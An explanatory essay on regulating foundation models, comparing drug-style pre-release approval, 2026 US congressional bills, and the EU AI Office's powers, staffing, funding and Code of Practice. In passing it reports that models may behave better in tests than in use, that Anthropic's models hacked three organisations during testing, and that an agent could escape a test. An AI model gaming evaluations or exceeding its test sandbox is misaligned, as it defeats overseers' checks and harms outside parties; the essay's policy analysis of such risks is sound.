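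Drug-style approval depends on the regulator being able to identify the product and the firm, observe development and testing, and measure the risks. Foundation models fit these conditions poorly. Another company can fine-tune an approved model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. A developer may hide a model, although training takes so much computing power that the regulator might detect it. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its rules after approval. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that five years after a group of drugs was approved, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

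Carpenter and Ezell think measurement may be the greatest obstacle. If the blood-drawing software succeeds with 735 of its 750 patients, its measured accuracy is 98 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. But if a model refuses all 750 dangerous requests that testers send it, its true failure rate could still be about 0.4 per cent, or one in 250, and an attacker can try thousands of times with requests the testers never imagined. Carpenter and Ezell add that a model may learn to behave better in tests than in use. The financial alternative has a similar weakness, since the stress tests run before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

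Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. US drug law began in 1906 without a veto over most drugs, and building the modern system took decades of work in statistics and pharmacology, as well as several crises. Reporting rules and better tests could prepare the way for AI approval too. This supports Stein and Dunlop's plan for light early gates. But Carpenter and Ezell recognise that learning gradually is risky because the most severe harms might be hard to recover from.

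### Free speech and innovation

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that because AI models produce speech, requiring approval before release may be a prior restraint, where the government blocks speech before anyone can hear it. US courts are very suspicious of such restraints under the First Amendment. The essay instead recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and rapid responses to specific threats.

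The objection does not apply directly in the EU, where Dunlop was working. In the US, the best reply is that a test of whether a model can break into a computer system does not depend on the opinions the model expresses. This reply is weaker for some of the harms Stein and Dunlop wanted regulators to consider, such as misinformation. A US approval system would be safer from legal challenge if it covered only dangerous capabilities, but it would then leave out many of the social harms that concerned them.

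One objection to approval is that it slows innovation by delaying useful products along with dangerous ones, and the people who would have benefited are hard to count. Late-stage drug trials can last one to four years, far longer than the usual gap between new AI models. Stein and Dunlop reply that the FDA has faster routes for products similar to existing ones and approves some drugs with severe risks because their benefits are high. But a foundation model has so many uses that its total benefit is as hard to estimate as its total risk. Stein and Dunlop also do not estimate the harm delay would cause, which is a gap in their case. Some critics prefer to rely on liability after harm occurs, but Carpenter and Ezell observe that many industries have both liability and approval.

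### The American proposals of 2026

The US government has moved some way towards checks before release. Roll Call reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most advanced ones. In July, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency and independent assessments. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, it would apply only to developers that spend substantially on AI research, to spare smaller firms.

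The July text also narrowed the range of harms. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of a listed kind. This definition gives testers a clearer target than "safety", but it would not cover a model that disadvantages thousands of job applicants.

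Pressure for binding rules grew in September. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them.

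*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills in Congress as of 4 December, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
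| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy), a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to Stein and Dunlop's approval gate because it combines outside testing with approval by a regulator. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests the reviews have become less voluntary in practice. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The SAFE AI Act would go further than Stein and Dunlop's gate by having models tested before a company uses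 them internally, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

There is no evidence that *Safe before sale* influenced any of these bills. The idea was already common in the US when Stein and Dunlop wrote the paper. They counted 43 submissions to one federal consultation in 2023 that mentioned the FDA as an inspiration for overseeing AI.

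## What kind of regulator did he call for, and how does the EU AI Office compare?

Dunlop wanted a central EU regulator with enough money, staff and legal power to check developers' claims for itself. The EU created an AI Office in 2024, and it has had strong powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It is still far smaller than the safety regulators that the Ada Lovelace Institute cited as examples to follow. Its planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic had not begun by early December 2026.

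### The office in the 2023 briefing

The Ada Lovelace Institute's autumn 2023 briefing mostly endorsed powers the European Parliament had already proposed for an EU AI office. The office would lead cases that involved several countries or widespread breaches. The institute feared that enforcement would otherwise vary between countries, as it had under the GDPR. It cited a Brookings article that judged only Spain well prepared among the EU's five most populous members. The office's inspectors could visit a developer unannounced or examine its systems remotely. The office could also issue binding guidance, so it could respond to a new problem without waiting for the EU to amend the Act.

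The office would track what new models can do and prepare for their effects, using information that only a regulator can demand. It would publish records of serious incidents, including near misses, where something goes wrong but nobody is harmed. Whistleblowers and people affected by AI could also report incidents. The institute pointed to civil aviation, where it credited shared incident records with encouraging a culture of safety, and where the risk of death fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The records don't explain all of that fall, and a plane crash is much easier to recognise than a screening tool's unfair rejection of a job applicant.

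The institute also wanted a standing panel of ordinary people, or a citizens' assembly, within the office's Advisory Forum. The office would consult it on issues like the release of large foundation models and changes to the list of high-risk uses. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried similar public assemblies. In his early 2024 interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Dunlop called these experiments valuable but wanted a formal version overseen by a regulator.

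The Ada Lovelace Institute backed a separate Benchmarking Institute, an idea from the Parliament's industry committee, which would work with national measurement authorities on tests and safety thresholds for AI models. This was meant to address the lack of agreed tests, which also weakens the case for approving AI models the way drugs are approved.

### Who would pay

The institute argued that the EU should fund its AI regulator at least as well as the regulators of aviation, nuclear power, medicines, road and rail. It cited Britain, where the Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had around £90 million and 700 staff. It said an EU agency for AI could reasonably expect well above these levels of funding and staff because the EU market is much larger.

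Market size is a rough guide to a regulator's workload. An aviation authority oversees many airlines, airports and pilots, while few companies can afford to train the largest models. The comparison fits better if the regulator also handles high-risk products across the EU, as the institute intended. Dunlop repeated the call for equal funding in his 2024 interview but did not give the figures.

The institute proposed funding the regulator through a compulsory fee on developers above a threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power or spending on training. Its precedent was the European Medicines Agency, which gets 80 per cent of its funding from the companies it regulates. Another precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the largest online platforms pay for their own supervision. Such a fee makes the companies that create the risk pay for the checks, and the regulator's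 income can grow with the industry.

A regulator may go easy on the companies that fund it. In an October 2024 paper, Dunlop, Stein and Bernardi warned that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. The danger is greatest when a company hires its own auditor, because it can choose a more lenient one next time. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a way to avoid this, in which companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, so that no assessor depends on the company it assesses.

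A statutory levy gives companies even less influence, because they can't withhold the money when they dislike a decision. It would still leave the AI Office dependent on a handful of very large payers. If the fee rose with computing power, the office would also lose income whenever it stopped a large training run. Lawmakers could fix the office's budget in advance and cover any shortfall from public funds. With that protection, the levy seems a smaller threat to independence than the regulator's need for industry expertise.

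### The office that exists

The AI Act did not create a levy or an independent agency. The AI Office is part of the European Commission and both promotes and regulates AI. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including one for safety, one for regulation and compliance, and others for robotics, innovation and health. Public funding doesn't remove political pressure, because the Commission is also responsible for Europe's competitiveness and its relations with Washington. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, noted that recent EU fines on American technology companies had annoyed President Trump.

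| The institute's proposal | The AI Office in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lead cross-border cases | Supervises general-purpose models across the EU and supports joint investigations by national authorities |
| Unannounced inspections | Can demand documents, interview staff and evaluate models, but the Act's rules for models provide for no surprise visits |
| Monitoring and foresight | Studies emerging risks, with a Scientific Panel that can alert it to dangerous models |
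| Binding guidance | Issues guidelines and helps the Commission prepare secondary legislation |
| Published incident records, with near misses | Receives developers' reports of serious incidents, with no general duty to publish them |
| Citizens' panel | An Advisory Forum of industry, academia and civil society, without a standing panel of citizens |
| Benchmarking Institute | Develops tests and benchmarks itself |
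| Levy on large developers | None |

Work on benchmarks continues without a separate institute. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a RAND working paper that acknowledges Dunlop's comments, proposed an EU taskforce on standards for evaluating models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has since suggested judging systemic risk by combining a model's capabilities with its results on safety benchmarks. It described the available benchmarks as still in development, so the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute identified in 2023 remains.

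The office has also struggled to hire. In June 2024 it planned to have 140 employees, 60 of them already at the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that by about September 2025 the office had more than 125 employees but still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. Applicants had to be EU citizens, and some took other jobs while they waited months for an answer.

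The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies advanced models but has no law to enforce, had about 250 staff at the time, around 90 of them technical. It could hire people of almost any nationality and pay above normal civil service rates. It started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million, or about £41 million at Transformer's exchange rates. The AI Office's funding was less than a third of the aviation regulator's revenue in the briefing and less than half of the nuclear regulator's. These comparisons with annual revenue are approximate because Transformer doesn't give the period the AI Office's funding covers.

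The AI Office had more staff in 2026. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary answer that the office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted slightly fewer, 36, in the unit that evaluates models. At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies. If the earlier total doesn't already include them, the office has about 180 staff, about a quarter as many as the nuclear regulator.

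In an open letter reported in September by AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the enforcement team from 36 to 160 people by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before 2 August 2026 the office depended largely on companies' goodwill to see their models. Virkkunen gave her figures after a member of the Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to oversee models like Mythos, which Anthropic had offered to let the EU's cybersecurity agency access. She said that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to their models.

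The office can now request a developer's documents and test results, hold a structured dialogue about gaps in them, and then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Scientific Panel can prompt an investigation with a formal alert. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, and the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which partly meets the institute's demand about incident reports.

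Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Its first serious test involved events from before its powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was making inquiries about both by mid-October.

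Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption makes sense for a law about products, but an AI agent that escapes from a test can harm outsiders before there is a product to regulate. Through the institute's proposed notice of large training runs, the office would have learned that a powerful model was coming, but the notice alone would not have settled whether the office could investigate a failed test.

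Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. The delay does not prove that the Commission is weak, since a case that fails in court would do more harm than a slow one. Still, in October Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission had faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement.

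### Independent assessment and the Code of Practice

After negotiators left a requirement for outside assessment out of the Act, the Code of Practice was the best remaining chance to bring it back. Dunlop kept arguing for compulsory outside assessment in 2024. *An infrastructure for safety and trust in European AI*, the undated work on his Ada Lovelace Institute staff page, is subtitled *Mandating independent safety assessment*. In his interview, he said the AI Office would need diverse experts to carry out third-party evaluations.

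The 2023 briefing explains how compulsory assessment would work. Notified bodies, the organisations that EU governments designate to check products, would examine a developer's quality management system and technical documentation, with help from accredited auditors. Regulators that lacked the expertise at first could bring in independent specialists and learn from them.

Dunlop expected the Code to be voluntary and led by industry. It is voluntary, but experts appointed by the Commission wrote it. Their first draft included external testing and would have made developers report the largest models two weeks before training began, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The reporting requirement was very close to the institute's demand for notice of training runs.

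The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, narrowed the third-party evaluations and dropped performance indicators (LexisNexis, *EU AI Act*, 2025). Nine days later, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued that the Code had to require outside assessment to protect citizens and give European businesses confidence in the models they build on. The drafters had little bargaining power because a voluntary code needs companies to sign it. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that several large developers had said they would not sign the previous version.

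The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and developers that sign it must give the AI Office a safety report before release. Both the developer's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model. The developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

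After release, developers that sign the Code must give selected outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on good-faith testing. These commitments provide much of the "safe harbour" that the institute failed to get into the Act, but they bind only signatories, and each developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

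The Code therefore provides for more outside testing than the Act does, but not for the independent decision Dunlop wanted. The developer finds the evaluator and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the report, but the release doesn't need its approval. The final text also contains less detail on how developers should design their risk assessments, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. This makes a weak assessment harder to challenge.

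By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties, but they can show compliance another way. The Act lets the Commission impose common rules on all companies, as Dunlop had wanted, if a code is late or inadequate, but the Commission judged this one adequate in August 2025.

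### The case for developers' own assessments

Developers have good arguments for doing most of the testing themselves. They know their models best, and the institute acknowledged that they had most of the expertise for now. They can test throughout training, while an outsider may get only a few weeks before release. Giving more people deep access to an unreleased model also increases the risk of theft, and there are few qualified evaluators.

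Industry groups also argued on legal grounds that a code requiring more than internal testing goes beyond what lawmakers agreed, because the Act accepts internal testing. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* warned that this could put companies that sign at a disadvantage. This is a fair objection to using a code to reintroduce what the negotiators rejected, but it doesn't show that internal testing works as well as external testing.

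The institute's research weakens part of its case. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reported the institute's finding that evaluations are useful but can't establish on their own that products built on a foundation model are safe. Even so, a developer under pressure to release has reasons to choose easier tests or interpret unclear results favorably, and an outsider can catch both. It makes sense for developers to test continuously and for outsiders to repeat important tests and add their own. The Code roughly follows this division, but its exception for developers who find no evaluator could apply to many of them while there are few evaluators.

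### Monitoring after release

In *Safe beyond sale* (28 June 2024), Stein and Dunlop turned to harms that nobody can find before release, such as those that arise when two AI systems interact. They wanted regulators to collect data on which applications and industries use a model (integration data), what people do with those applications (usage data), and what harms, near misses and wider effects on society occur (incident data).

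The October 2024 paper with Bernardi explains why governments should link these data. Suppose 50 people complain that a recruitment tool rejected them because of their names. That is one complaint per hundred applicants if the tool has screened 5,000 people, but one per 100,000 if it has screened five million, although many victims may never know they have reason to complain. Integration data would show whether other recruitment tools use the same model, and therefore whether to correct the model or just one product.

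Stein and colleagues listed information that governments could start requesting. Hosts could report the total volume of use, how it breaks down by industry and region, and how often the service fails. Application developers could report what people use the product for and how far it can operate other tools, such as a web browser. Governments could begin with voluntary requests, but companies with the most to hide may then provide less than others, so Stein and colleagues thought the law might need to require companies to report safety-critical information.

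Privacy is the most serious objection. Stein and Dunlop wrote that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. Collecting only totals for each industry avoids most of this problem, and the UK's statistics office already receives anonymised card-payment data in a similar way. Stein and Dunlop also mentioned limiting closer monitoring to high-risk industries and businesses that use autonomous agents. Companies also worry that figures on use by industry could show competitors where to find customers.

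The Code covers the incident part of this plan fairly well for the most capable models. Developers must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and must keep their reports up to date. The Code allows longer for other harms, up to ten days for a death. But a near miss alone does not require a report, and neither the Act nor the Code makes hosts report regularly how much each industry uses a model. The AI Office can therefore count the serious incidents reported, but it will often lack the usage figures to work out how common they are.
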